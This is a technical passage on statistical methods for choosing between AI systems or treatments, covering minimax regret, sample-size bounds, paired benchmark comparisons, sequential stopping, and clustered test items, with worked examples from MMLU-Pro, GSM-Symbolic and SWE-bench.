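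Another response to the risk of a bad sample is to divide the population between the options. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* gives the example of a treatment with 100 successes and 99 failures, scored +1 and −1, against a status quo worth 0. Under the empirical success rule everyone gets the treatment, but if one success had been a failure, nobody would. A rule that minimises the worst-case average squared regret gives the treatment to 54% of people, or 46% if that one result changes. In another example, with a single noisy observation, this rule lowers the standard deviation of regret from 0.37 to 0.27 but raises average regret from 0.16 to 0.21. Opocher finds it hard to imagine a policymaker assigning a whole population at random. A software buyer could quite easily split its requests between two systems, although it would have to pay for and maintain both.

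### When one patient per arm is enough

A trial with one patient per arm can be large enough under this criterion because an epsilon of 15 points is generous. Even setting epsilon to the smallest difference that matters in practice can be lenient, because choosing between treatments that far apart by coin toss has an expected regret of only half the difference.

In MSLT-II that difference was 5 points. With epsilon at 5 points, the normal approximation gives about 7 patients per arm, though it is too optimistic for samples this small. Manski and Tetenov got 244 because they used 0.85 points instead. The objection is therefore a good reason to choose epsilon carefully, and it applies just as much to AI buyers. For the hospital, 5 points is 5,000 extra errors a year, and 0.85 points is 850. Test items usually cost much less than trial patients, so a buyer can often pay for the larger test that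 a small epsilon requires.

### Errors that do not matter equally

Regret counts a point lost by adopting a worse treatment the same as a point lost by rejecting a better one. Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, treats these losses differently and calls them Type I and Type II regret, respectively. A planner who is more concerned about mistaken adoption can multiply Type I regret by a weight K, then choose the rule with the smallest worst-case weighted regret.

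Standard tests imply very large weights. Opocher reports that, for normally distributed estimates, a 5% test is the best rule for a planner with K of about 102, and a 1% test for one with K of about 970. Under the 5% test, the worst Type I regret is about 0.008 standard errors and the worst Type II regret is about 0.84, and K is roughly the ratio of the two. Few people would choose such a large weight, but a K of 2 or 3 may be reasonable.

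Manski (2026) argues in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* that deference to standard care makes sense only when standard care is known to work well. His example is an early COVID-19 trial in which 19 of 99 patients died on the drugs lopinavir–ritonavir and 25 of 100 died on standard care alone. The investigators reported no benefit because the difference was not statistically significant, although no standard treatment was then known to work well. The much larger RECOVERY trial later weakened this example by finding that the drugs did not reduce deaths. Adopting them would have exposed patients to side effects without benefit.

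For an AI buyer, asymmetry matters most when one of the systems is already in use. Replacing it takes money and staff time, which the buyer can convert to points of accuracy and subtract from the new system's score. If that deduction is 1 point, the buyer should switch when the new system leads by more than 1 point, however many items the test has. The lead needed for statistical significance, by contrast, shrinks as the test grows. When both systems are new, the buyer has no reason to treat either as the default. The hospital still has to pick one, even though A's 3-point lead is not statistically significant.

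Incentives can also justify caution. Manski and Tetenov limit their argument to treatments already in use, because a regulator that approves new drugs has to consider how companies will respond to its rules. An AI buyer who invites bids from many vendors is in a similar position, because vendors with mediocre systems have a reason to bid if a lucky test result is enough to win the contract.

### The Bayesian objection

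A Bayesian would object that planning for the worst state ignores information about which states are likely. A decision maker who assigns a probability to each state can also work out whether a test is worth its cost.

Suppose the hospital knows from past comparisons that the gaps between shortlisted systems follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. Choosing by coin toss would lose 0.8 points on average compared with always choosing the better system, or about 800 extra errors a year. Testing each system on 300 messages, with true rates around 82%, would reduce this to about 370. The hospital can weigh the 430 errors avoided against the work of having nurses mark 600 messages. It could not estimate that benefit from maximum regret alone.

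Manski still cautions that the prior, the probability distribution assigned before the test, needs a credible basis. He quotes the statistician James Berger's warning that a Bayesian analysis can be "terrible in a practical sense if an inappropriate prior distribution is used." The objection is probably weaker for AI buyers than for doctors, since many AI systems have public scores on related tasks. But a prior built from last year's systems may be wrong about this year's, and a buyer who doubts it can use the regret guarantee as a check.

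### When the test affects the people it is meant to help

The calculations for MSLT-II ignore losses among the trial's own patients. In *Prior-Free Sample Size Design for Test-and-Roll Experiments*, Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026) count those losses in a finite population and find that choosing the trial size by minimax regret makes trials implausibly small, with 18 patients out of a population of 200 and 230 out of 10,000.

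A rough calculation shows why. In a small trial with m patients in total, regret is greatest when the treatments are close and hard to tell apart, and the total is about 0.17·N/√m for a population of N. In a large trial, regret is greatest when one treatment cures everyone and the other cures nobody. Half the trial's patients then miss a certain cure, for a total regret of m/2. Hardly any investigator would expect this extreme state, but it keeps the trial small because its regret grows with m. Setting the two totals equal gives m = (0.34N)^(2/3), or about 17 patients for a population of 200 and 226 for 10,000, close to the exact answers.

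Kawato and Sakaguchi propose adding pairs of patients as long as, in some state, another pair would help the remaining population more than it would harm the trial's patients. Once they exclude success rates very close to 0 or 1, this rule gives the limit of one third of the population, or roughly 3,300 patients out of 10,000.

An AI buyer who tests on stored items avoids this objection, because the buyer can choose epsilon and pay for as many items as that epsilon requires. The objection applies if the hospital lets both systems sort live messages, since some patients could then wait longer for urgent care.

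## Open LLM Leaderboard and MMLU-Pro: two models answer the same questions

The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models run by Hugging Face, put the same questions to every model. Statisticians call this a paired design, and most comparisons of AI systems use it. A trial of two antibiotics, by contrast, needs a separate group of patients for each drug, because a patient who has recovered on one can't then be used to test the other. One of the leaderboard's later tests, MMLU-Pro, has 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects.

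The trial calculation assumes that the two arms are independent. This assumption fails when both models answer the same questions, because a question that one model gets wrong will often be one the other gets wrong too. The questions may still be independent draws from a larger population, which would be enough to derive the regret guarantee again.

### The paired bound

For each item, the buyer subtracts system B's score from system A's. The difference lies between −1 and 1. With right-or-wrong scoring, it is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The expected difference is the gap. The buyer adopts A if the average difference over N shared items is positive.

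Suppose A is truly better by D. B can draw level or lead only if the average difference falls at least D below its expected value. Each item adds its difference divided by N, a term whose range is 2/N wide, so the total of the squared widths is N × 4/N² = 4/N. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

P(adopting the worse system) ≤ exp(−ND²/2).

Multiplying by D gives a bound on regret, which is largest at D = 1/√N. Therefore

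maximum regret ≤ e^(−1/2)/√N ≈ 0.61/√N,

and the buyer needs

N ≥ 1/(e·epsilon²) ≈ 0.368/epsilon².

The bound gives 3,679 shared items for an epsilon of 0.01 and 148 for an epsilon of 0.05. It holds for any pair of systems because the derivation makes no assumption about how their scores on the same item are related.

The paired test needs twice as many answers as the unpaired trial for the same guarantee. Both systems answer all 3,679 questions, whereas the unpaired trial splits about 3,680 questions between them, 1,840 each. Pairing doesn't help here because Hoeffding's inequality depends only on the range of the differences. The bound must hold even when half the differences are near 1 and half near −1. In that case B is right exactly when A is wrong, so pairing cancels no noise. Real systems get many of the same questions right and wrong, but this doesn't change the range, so it doesn't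 reduce the number of questions the bound requires.

### How often the systems disagree

The useful quantity is the discordance rate q, the share of items that exactly one of the two systems gets right. The variance of the difference is q − D², which is at most q, so the standard error of the average difference is at most √(q/N). The rule that maximum regret is about 0.17 standard errors then gives

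maximum regret ≈ 0.17·√(q/N), or N ≈ 0.029·q/epsilon².

If the systems disagree in this sense on 20% of items, about 58 shared items are enough for an epsilon of 0.01. The number rises to 289 if they might disagree on every item. That is the total for two arms of 145 observations each, minus the one observation that Schlag showed to be redundant.

In the hospital example, splitting 600 messages between the two systems gave a maximum regret of about 0.7 points. If both systems sort all 600 messages, the maximum is still 0.7 when nothing limits q, but it falls to 0.3 when q is at most 0.2. The nurses also need to mark only the messages on which the systems differ, about 120 of the 600 if q is 0.2. Each message is either urgent or routine, so when the systems give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, and the difference is 0.

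A buyer can often find an upper limit for q before the main test. If both systems are right at least 90% of the time, at most 20% of items have an error from either one, so q cannot exceed 0.2. The buyer can also find a limit without an answer key, by counting how often the systems give different answers on a sample of work. The gap can never be larger than q, so two systems that differ on fewer than 1% of messages cannot be more than 1 point apart. If epsilon is 1 point, the hospital could then pick either one without asking a nurse to mark anything.

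*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many tests the variance of the paired difference is close to p(1 − p), where p is a model's accuracy. This implies a discordance rate of about 25% at 50% accuracy and 16% at 80%, half the rate expected if the two models' successes were independent.

Discordance rates vary widely between pairs of models. The item counts in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) give rates from 0.4% to 26% for neighbouring models in the leaderboard's top ten on MMLU-Pro. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a model and a compressed copy of it, and the median rate was 12%. Unrelated systems probably disagree more often.

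Singh's data also show that a buyer can't infer q from the scores. In 145 of the comparisons, both versions had the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different items right. A harder test doesn't necessarily produce more disagreement either. The median disagreement rate was 4.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 14% on the easier MMLU.

The table applies these formulas to three tests of very different sizes. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions selected from GPQA. The 30-problem test is as long as the two papers set each year for the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, combined.

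| Test | Shared items | Maximum regret, Hoeffding bound (points) | Normal approximation, any q (points) | Normal approximation, q = 0.2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| AIME, two papers | 30 | 11 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

All of these figures assume that the items are independent draws from the work that matters to the buyer, which is unlikely to be true of problems from a mathematics contest.

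### Finite-sample bounds that use the variance

The normal approximation is accurate here but it isn't a guarantee. Bernstein's inequality, an older relative of Hoeffding's, is valid at every sample size and takes account of the variance as well as the range. For right-or-wrong scores in a paired test it gives

P(adopting the worse system) ≤ exp(−ND²/(2q + 2D/3)).

When the gap is small, the term 2D/3 has little effect, and the number of items needed is roughly proportional to q. With q at most 0.2 and an epsilon of 0.01, about 760 shared items are enough, whereas Hoeffding's inequality requires 3,679. The normal approximation still gives only 58, about a thirteenth of 760, for the same reason as in the drug trial.

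Bernstein's inequality needs a ceiling on the variance in advance. An empirical Bernstein bound uses the variance of the sample itself and adds a correction for the chance that this variance came out too low. In a common version for differences between −1 and 1, the observed average exceeds the true gap by more than

√(2V·ln(2/delta)/N) + 14·ln(2/delta)/(3(N − 1))

with probability at most delta, where V is the sample variance.

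The two leading models on MMLU-Pro were calme-3.2-78b and calme-3.1-78b. Kotawala counted 253 questions that only the first answered correctly and 111 that only the second did, so the first led by 1.18 points, with a discordance rate of 3%. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality allows for an error of 2.2 points in that lead, so the second model might still be better. The empirical Bernstein bound allows for an error of just under 0.6 points at the same confidence level, so the first model is ahead by at least 0.6.

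The advantage disappears in small tests because the second term of the formula is proportional to 1/N rather than 1/√N, so it grows faster as the number of items falls. With 198 items and a discordance rate of 20%, both methods give a margin of error of about 17 points. With 30 items, the second term alone is 59 points, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a smaller margin.

### Several answers to the same question

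Language models often give different answers to the same question when it is repeated. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score into one part from the choice of questions and another from the randomness of each answer. Averaging K answers per question divides the second part by K but does not change the first.

In Miller's example of a test with 198 questions, the smallest gap that a 5% significance test would detect 80% of the time is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. The same change lowers the maximum regret from about 0.8 points to a little under 0.5. Wang finds that in paired comparisons the randomness of answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that averaging over several answers to each problem cuts the typical standard error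 of a paired comparison from 4 points to between 1 and 2.

Averaging ten answers to each question again does not improve the guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality, because the average has the same possible range as a single score. The ten answers still count as one item, so a tester who treats 198 questions as 1,980 will badly overstate the precision. Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to reduce noise. Doing so can change the model's average score. It can also make the choice of questions matter more, because questions that the model sometimes gets right can become ones that it always gets right or always gets wrong.

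### Rankings that miss the power target

Leaderboards display many gaps that are too small for a conventional test to confirm. Kotawala compared five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which gives 40 pairwise comparisons, and calculated how many items a paired 5% test would need to detect each displayed gap with 80% power. The task had too few items in 11 of the 40 comparisons. These were all seven with a gap of 2 points or less and four of the ten with a gap between 2 and 5 points. MMLU-Pro had too few questions for four of the nine pairs of neighbours in its top ten, even when Kotawala ignored the subject groups and treated all 12,032 questions as independent.

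Across the 40 comparisons, a formula for two independent samples required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired calculation. This agrees well with Wang's finding that pairing roughly halves the variance. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but the sample-size formula in Miller's paper is paired.

A buyer can choose between two models with little expected regret even when the test can't resolve which is better. The gap has to be at least 2.8 standard errors to meet Kotawala's target, but maximum regret under the empirical success rule is 0.17 standard errors, about 16 times smaller. If a test can only just resolve a gap of 1.6 points, expected regret is therefore at most about 0.1 points. Miller suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which 969 are needed to detect a 3-point gap. The maximum regret in that example is less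 than 0.2 points.

In the closest pair on MMLU-Pro, Arcee-Blitz alone was right on 1,449 questions and Homer-Qwen2.5-72B alone on 1,439. Kotawala calculates that confirming a gap this small would take about 2.7 million questions, but a buyer who picks Arcee-Blitz has a maximum regret of about 0.08 points at the observed discordance rate. The other three unresolved pairs have lower maximum regret. After seeing the result, the buyer can also say with 95% confidence that Homer-Qwen2.5-72B is better by no more than about 0.65 points.

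Anyone who publishes a claim that one model beats another does need the stricter standard. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 10,042 items, gemma-7B led Llama-3-8B by 0.46 points. One version of the usual paired test gives a p-value of 0.049 and another gives 0.054, so whether the lead is significant at the 0.05 level depends on the version used. A buyer with no other reason to prefer either model would choose gemma-7B in both cases.

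### Normal-theory intervals in small tests

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against relying on the central limit theorem when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, with the model's true accuracy drawn at random between 0 and 100%, and checked how often the usual 95% interval contained the true value. It did so 92.5% of the time with 100 items and less often with fewer. In paired comparisons on small tests, every non-Bayesian method they tried fell well short of its stated confidence.

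The normal approximation still gave correct sample sizes for drug trials with as few as one patient per arm, partly because that calculation used the largest possible variance, fixed before the trial. The intervals of Bowyer and colleagues use a variance estimated from the same few items. Maximum regret also depends on the middle of the normal curve, where the approximation is good, whereas a 95% interval depends on the tails.

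The estimated variance can be badly wrong. Suppose two systems solve the same 27 of 30 contest problems. The observed discordance rate and the estimated standard error are both zero, so the normal-theory interval for the gap has no width. But two systems with a true discordance rate of 9.5% would show no disagreement in 30 problems about 5% of the time. The buyer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the gap is below about 9.5 points.

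For a single system's accuracy, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which behaves well in small samples, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. For paired comparisons, they recommend a Bayesian model that includes the correlation between the two systems. This model also gives the probability that A is better than B, which a regret guarantee cannot provide, but in small tests that probability depends noticeably on the prior. A buyer who only has to fix N in advance can avoid relying on a prior by using a ceiling on q that doesn't come from the test.

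### Stopping once one system leads

The bounds so far require the number of items to be fixed in advance. Testers have good reason to stop sooner, since each item costs money and a large gap shows up quickly. But if they stop as soon as one system is ahead, the number of items is no longer fixed and the bounds don't apply.

With right-or-wrong scores, the first lead appears at the first item that only one system gets right. The worse system wins that item with probability (q − D)/(2q), where q is the discordance rate and D is the gap between the systems. If the tester stops there and picks the leader, regret is D(q − D)/(2q), which reaches its maximum of q/8 when D = q/2. With q = 0.2, the maximum is 2.5 points, whether the tester prepared 58 items or 58,000.

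Waiting for a larger lead solves this if the tester chooses the size of the lead beforehand. If testing stops when one system is k items ahead, the chance that the worse system reaches that lead first is 1/(1 + r^k), where r = (q + D)/(q − D) is the ratio of items won by the better system to items won by the worse one. For q = 0.2 and a lead of three items, maximum regret is about 0.9 points. The test takes 45 items on average when the systems are equally good and fewer when they are not. A test of fixed length would need about 69 items for the same guarantee. Early stopping is not harmful in itself, but its regret has to be calculated separately, and this test will occasionally run much longer than 69 items.

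Testers can safely check how often the two systems disagree while the test is running, because the disagreement rate doesn't indicate which system wins the disagreements. If they find more disagreement than expected, they can extend the test, provided that nobody looks at which system is ahead.

### Guarantees that hold at every look

Testers often want to watch the scores continuously and stop for any reason, but this raises the error rate of ordinary methods. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models on 2,000 items and checked the ranking 200 times along the way. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs. With a single planned check, the same methods did so in less than 4% of runs.

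Their alternative uses a time-uniform bound, which holds at all sample sizes at once. It works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and, on every item, bets a fixed fraction of their money that A will outscore B. If A is not better than B, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%. The tester can therefore declare A better whenever the money reaches 20 dollars, however many times they have checked the results. Khosravi and Huo combine such bets across all pairs of models, and their method produced a false statement in 1.6% of the simulated runs.

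A time-uniform test needs more items to separate close pairs. Kotawala estimates that on MMLU-Pro it needs 2.15 times as many as a fixed-sample test for the same power. In simulations based on two real pairs, it stopped on average at 1.8 to 2.3 times the fixed sample size. It also left five of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten unresolved, one more than the fixed-sample test. Khosravi and Huo report a smaller disadvantage when someone checks the results only once, halfway through a benchmark. On five of six benchmarks, their method confirmed at least as many differences as the best fixed-sample method. This is partly because they treat the benchmark as a finite list, so half of the uncertainty about the final score is gone by the halfway point. A buyer who cares about a wider population of questions can't count on that advantage.

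Time-uniform bounds can use the variance too. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, build an empirical Bernstein version and apply it to repeated complete runs of MMLU-Pro, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and two other benchmarks. On GSM8K, two runs were enough to confirm 41 of the 45 pairwise differences among ten models. Their guarantee covers only the random variation between runs on the same questions. It doesn't cover how the models would do on new questions, so it does not bound regret on a buyer's own work.

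If the tester can decide in advance when to check the results, a method from clinical trials needs fewer items. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, checked results after each batch of 100 items and used a stricter significance threshold to allow for the repeated checks. They compared 1,000 pairs of leading models that handle both images and text. When the gap between two models was more than 2 points, they usually saved at least 60% of the items. When it was less than 1.2 points, they typically had to use the whole benchmark.

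For a buyer, this spends the most effort on the choices that matter least. Arviv and colleagues also tried stopping once the data showed that two models were within 2 points of each other, which saved many items for the closest pairs. A buyer can go further and stop as soon as a time-uniform interval rules out that the trailing system is better by more than epsilon. With a 95% interval, the choice then loses more than epsilon in at most 5% of tests, which is a high-probability guarantee rather than a bound on average regret.

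### Choosing the next item from earlier results

A tester can also save effort by using early answers to choose later questions. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe methods that estimate a model's ability after each answer and then pick the most informative question, in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on more efficient testing. They caution that different models then take different tests, and that the chosen questions may no longer represent the full benchmark. If A's early algebra mistakes lead the tester to ask it more algebra, A's average falls for reasons unrelated to the gap between the models. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the average's distance from the wrong expected value, and adding more items does not correct the error.

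Random selection with known probabilities can correct this. In *Which LLM to pick?*, Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues (2026) study a stream of prompts for which reference answers are expensive. Their method requests a reference answer more often when the candidate models' responses differ widely, then divides each loss by the probability of the request. A prompt selected with a one-in-ten chance therefore counts ten times, which keeps the expected total correct. They report needing up to 72% fewer reference answers than other selection methods.

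With weights, a worst-case guarantee requires many more test items. If the lowest selection probability is one in ten, a weighted paired difference can range from −10 to 10, and the Hoeffding sample size grows a hundredfold. The weighted terms are also dependent, because each selection probability depends on earlier results, but a version of Hoeffding's inequality covers such sequences. The hospital's nurses can skip messages on which both systems agree without using weights, because each of those differences is exactly 0.

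## GSM-Symbolic and SWE-bench: questions that share a source

The paired bound holds even when two systems make the same mistakes, but it requires the questions to be independent of one another, and those in GSM-Symbolic are not. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to produce 5,000 problems. A model that gets one of these problems wrong will probably get it wrong again when only the names and numbers change.

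A cluster is a group of items with a common source. The clusters are templates in GSM-Symbolic and code repositories in SWE-bench, where a model has to fix real problems in public software.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, found that they did worse on the new variants than on the 100 original questions, and took this as a sign of limited reasoning ability. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models and allowed for the shared templates, partly by resampling whole templates instead of single problems. The change in accuracy was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20. The other 12 may still do worse on the variants, but 5,000 problems from 100 templates are much weaker evidence than 5,000 independent problems.

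### Design effect and effective sample size

The intraclass correlation, rho, is the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between clusters. If rho is 0, the outcomes on two variants of one template are no more alike than the outcomes on any other two problems. If rho is 1, all variants of a template have the same outcome, so testing fifty gives no more information than testing one.

Take m items from one cluster, each with variance v. Any two of them have a covariance of rho·v. The variance of their sum is therefore m·v from the items themselves plus m(m − 1)·rho·v from the pairs. For independent items it would be m·v alone. The ratio of the two is the design effect:

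design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·rho.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to Kish's work on survey sampling in 1965. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give an equally precise estimate. With ten variants per template and a rho of 0.74, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, so 100 problems from ten templates give about the same precision as 13 independent problems.

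Writing more variants of each template hardly helps, because the effective sample size of R clusters cannot exceed R/rho, however many items each cluster has. The limit is 13.5 for ten templates. All 5,000 problems in GSM-Symbolic would be equivalent to about 134 independent problems.

When clusters differ in size, the exact design effect depends on an average cluster size that weights each cluster by its number of items. The usual advice is to use the unweighted average, which makes the design effect much too low if one cluster dominates. Suppose that 50 items in a 100-item test share a source and the other 50 each have their own. The unweighted average is about two items per cluster, so a rho of 0.1 gives a design effect of only 1.1. The weighted average is 25.5, which gives a design effect of 3.45.

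For three tests, Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for clustering. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM asks the same arithmetic problems in several languages. The design effect is the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error to the ordinary one.

| Test | Questions | Sources | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
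| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 3.5 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.2 | about 2,890 |

RACE-H has far fewer questions than DROP, but it measures a model's accuracy with the precision of a much larger independent sample.

### One hundred problems from ten templates

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked these formulas against real results. A small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempted problems from 250 GSM-Symbolic templates 64 times each. The templates included harder versions of the same 100 original questions. Qiu then drew many 100-problem tests from this pool, varying only the number of templates. Every test used 16 attempts per problem and the same mix of difficulty.

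| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 0.99 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 0.92 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 0.69 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 0.51 |

Coverage is the share of tests whose interval contained the model's score on the whole pool. The ordinary interval, which treats the problems as independent, stayed about 13.5 points wide throughout, so with ten templates it missed that score about half the time.

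Qiu also asked whether a tester could have predicted the loss of precision. Qiu estimated rho in a pilot on templates from 15 of the original questions and measured the actual spread on templates from the other 85. Over 20 random splits, the median estimate of rho was 0.74. With that value, the textbook formula implies that concentrating the test on ten templates multiplies the standard deviation by 2.8, the square root of 7.7, but the measured factor was 3.5.

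The difference comes from the test with 100 templates. It used a large share of the templates, including 40 of the 85 at the easiest level. Repeated tests therefore overlapped, and their scores varied less than they would have with an unlimited supply. After Qiu corrected for this, the median prediction was 3.49 and the median measurement was 3.52. Single splits were off by −13% to +16%. The factor of 2.8 is the right one for a buyer who regards the templates as a sample from a much larger supply.

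The pilot also helped correct the intervals after the test. When Qiu widened the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect, their coverage on the concentrated tests rose to between 93% and 98%. Resampling whole templates from within the test gave only 85% coverage with ten templates, because ten are too few to show reliably how much templates vary. The correction worked less well for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. With ten templates, the widened intervals covered the right value only 76% of the time.

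Anyone who repeats this exercise has to put all templates derived from the same original question in either the pilot or the held-out data. In Qiu's first version, they could be split between the two. Keeping them together left the results for average accuracy almost unchanged, but the estimate of rho for pass@16 fell from 0.42 to 0.28.

The value of 0.74 comes from one small model and describes success rates averaged over 16 attempts. With one attempt per problem, chance would add more variation within each template, so rho would be lower.

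### Repositories in SWE-bench

Tasks from one repository have much less in common than variants of one template. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 repositories, and Qiu analysed the public results of 129 systems on them. The median rho was 0.034, and most systems were between 0.007 and 0.073. After Qiu allowed for the difficulty of each task, the median fell to 0.012, so differences in task difficulty between repositories explain much of the repository effect.

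Even a small rho matters when clusters are large. The score on 40 randomly chosen tasks had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, compared with 9.0 points when 20 tasks came from each of two repositories. The 40 tasks from two repositories were about as informative as 26 random ones. When all 40 came from one repository, the ordinary 95% interval covered the system's score on the full benchmark only 83% of the time.

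A buyer can account for this at no cost because the results of earlier systems are public. Using ten randomly chosen systems as a pilot, Qiu predicted the typical change in standard deviation for the other 119 to within 3%, as long as the test used at least two repositories. A pilot of three systems was nearly as accurate.

The formula fits whenever a grouping explains some of the variance, whatever the reason. Qiu's results on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, are an example. MATH-500 has no source labels, so Qiu grouped its problems by subject and difficulty. In the pilot, rho was 0.40, which implied a 3.1-fold increase in the standard deviation, close to the measured 2.9. But the scores varied because each simulated test had a different mix of subjects and difficulty levels. When the mix was held fixed, the ordinary intervals covered the right score 99% of the time. Qiu therefore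 recommends fixing the mix first and then measuring rho for the sources that still vary.

### Counting sources in the regret bound

A tester can keep the regret guarantee by treating each cluster as a single observation. Suppose the tester draws R templates independently, gives both systems the same number of variants from each, and averages the paired differences within each template. The R averages are independent, they lie between −1 and 1, and their expected value is the gap between the systems. The paired bound therefore holds with R in place of the number of items:

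maximum regret ≤ 0.61/√R.

Ten templates give an epsilon of 0.19, whereas 100 independent items would give 0.06. For an epsilon of 0.05, the tester needs 148 templates. GSM-Symbolic has only 100, so the tester can't prove that guarantee with this bound, however many variants of each template are used.

If clusters differ in size and every item has equal weight, R becomes N²/Σm², where N is the number of items and Σm² is the sum of the squared cluster sizes. The test in which 50 of 100 items share a source has 51 clusters, but R in the bound is only about 3.9.

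The bound makes no assumption about rho, so it is safe but very pessimistic for SWE-bench, where 12 repositories of equal size would give a maximum regret of 0.18. Bernstein's inequality also applies to the cluster averages, and it can give a tighter bound if the tester can limit how much they vary. If the systems typically differ by no more than about 22 points on a template (a mean square of 0.05), 100 templates limit maximum regret to about 1.5 points instead of 6.1.

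The approximate repair is to divide the number of items by the design effect in the normal formula:

maximum regret ≈ 0.17·√(q × design effect/N),

where q is the discordance rate. With q = 0.2 and a design effect of 7.7, 100 shared problems limit maximum regret to about 2.1 points, compared with 0.8 if they were independent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this kind of substitution a first-order heuristic, since the design effect corrects only the variance. With ten clusters, the normal curve may also be a poor description of the average.

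Even the approximate formula shows when more variants of the same templates cannot help. At q = 0.2, an epsilon of 1 point takes 58 independent items. With a rho of 0.74, ten templates are worth at most 13.5 independent items, however many variants each has. The tester therefore needs at least 43 templates (58 × 0.74), and more unless each has a great many variants.

### Sources that overlap

Some tests have no independent clusters to count. Suppose a tester writes 100 prompts by combining each of ten scenarios with each of ten writing styles. Two prompts may have related outcomes if they share either a scenario or a style, and the shared styles link every scenario to every other.

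Janson, in *Large Deviations for Sums of Partly Dependent Random Variables*, extended Hoeffding's method to such cases by breaking the sum into smaller sums of independent terms. Here the tester can sort the prompts into ten groups of ten so that each group contains every scenario once and every style once. The prompts within a group are then independent, and the ordinary argument applies to each group. *Hölder-type inequalities and their applications to concentration and correlation bounds* (2015) gives the result for N outcomes between 0 and 1:

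P(average exceeds its expected value by t or more) ≤ exp(−2Nt²/χ*).

The fractional chromatic number, χ*, is essentially the smallest number of such groups. It can be a fraction because an item may belong partly to several groups. For example, if five items form a ring and each is related only to its two neighbours, χ* is 2.5.

A version for outcomes with other ranges, which *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (2022) includes in its survey, covers paired differences. It gives

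maximum regret ≤ 0.61·√(χ*/N).

For the 100 prompts, χ* is 10 and the bound is 0.19, the same as for ten independent items. If the clusters are separate and equally large, χ* equals the cluster size, and Janson's inequality gives the same bound as counting each cluster as one item.

With separate clusters of different sizes, Janson's inequality gives a looser bound than necessary because the largest cluster determines χ*. *When Janson meets McDiarmid* (2021) derives a tighter bound and gives an example with nine variables, three of which depend on one another. The nine count as three independent observations under Janson's inequality and as 81/15 = 5.4 under the formula for unequal clusters.

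### Clustering in the difference between systems

The values of rho for GSM-Symbolic and SWE-bench describe a single system's score, but a buyer choosing between two systems needs the intraclass correlation of the paired difference. A hard template lowers both scores, and much of that effect cancels when the buyer subtracts one from the other. The remaining effect is the change in A's advantage over B from template to template.

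Suppose each system solves half the problems, each system's scores have a rho of 0.74, and the two systems' successes are unrelated within each template. If their success rates across templates have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between their scores has a rho of about 0.22, and 100 problems from ten templates are equivalent to 33 independent ones. If the correlation is 0.5, the difference has a rho of 0.59, and the 100 problems are equivalent to only 16. If the systems do well on different templates, the difference can have a higher rho than either system's scores.

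*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions and points out that a subject effect shared by all models contributes little to the differences between them. Allowing only for subjects left the standard error of a difference at 1.57 points, close to the unpaired value. Also allowing for individual questions reduced it to 1.30. But the analysis assumes that each subject is equally hard for all six models, so it cannot detect that one model is better at law and another at physics.

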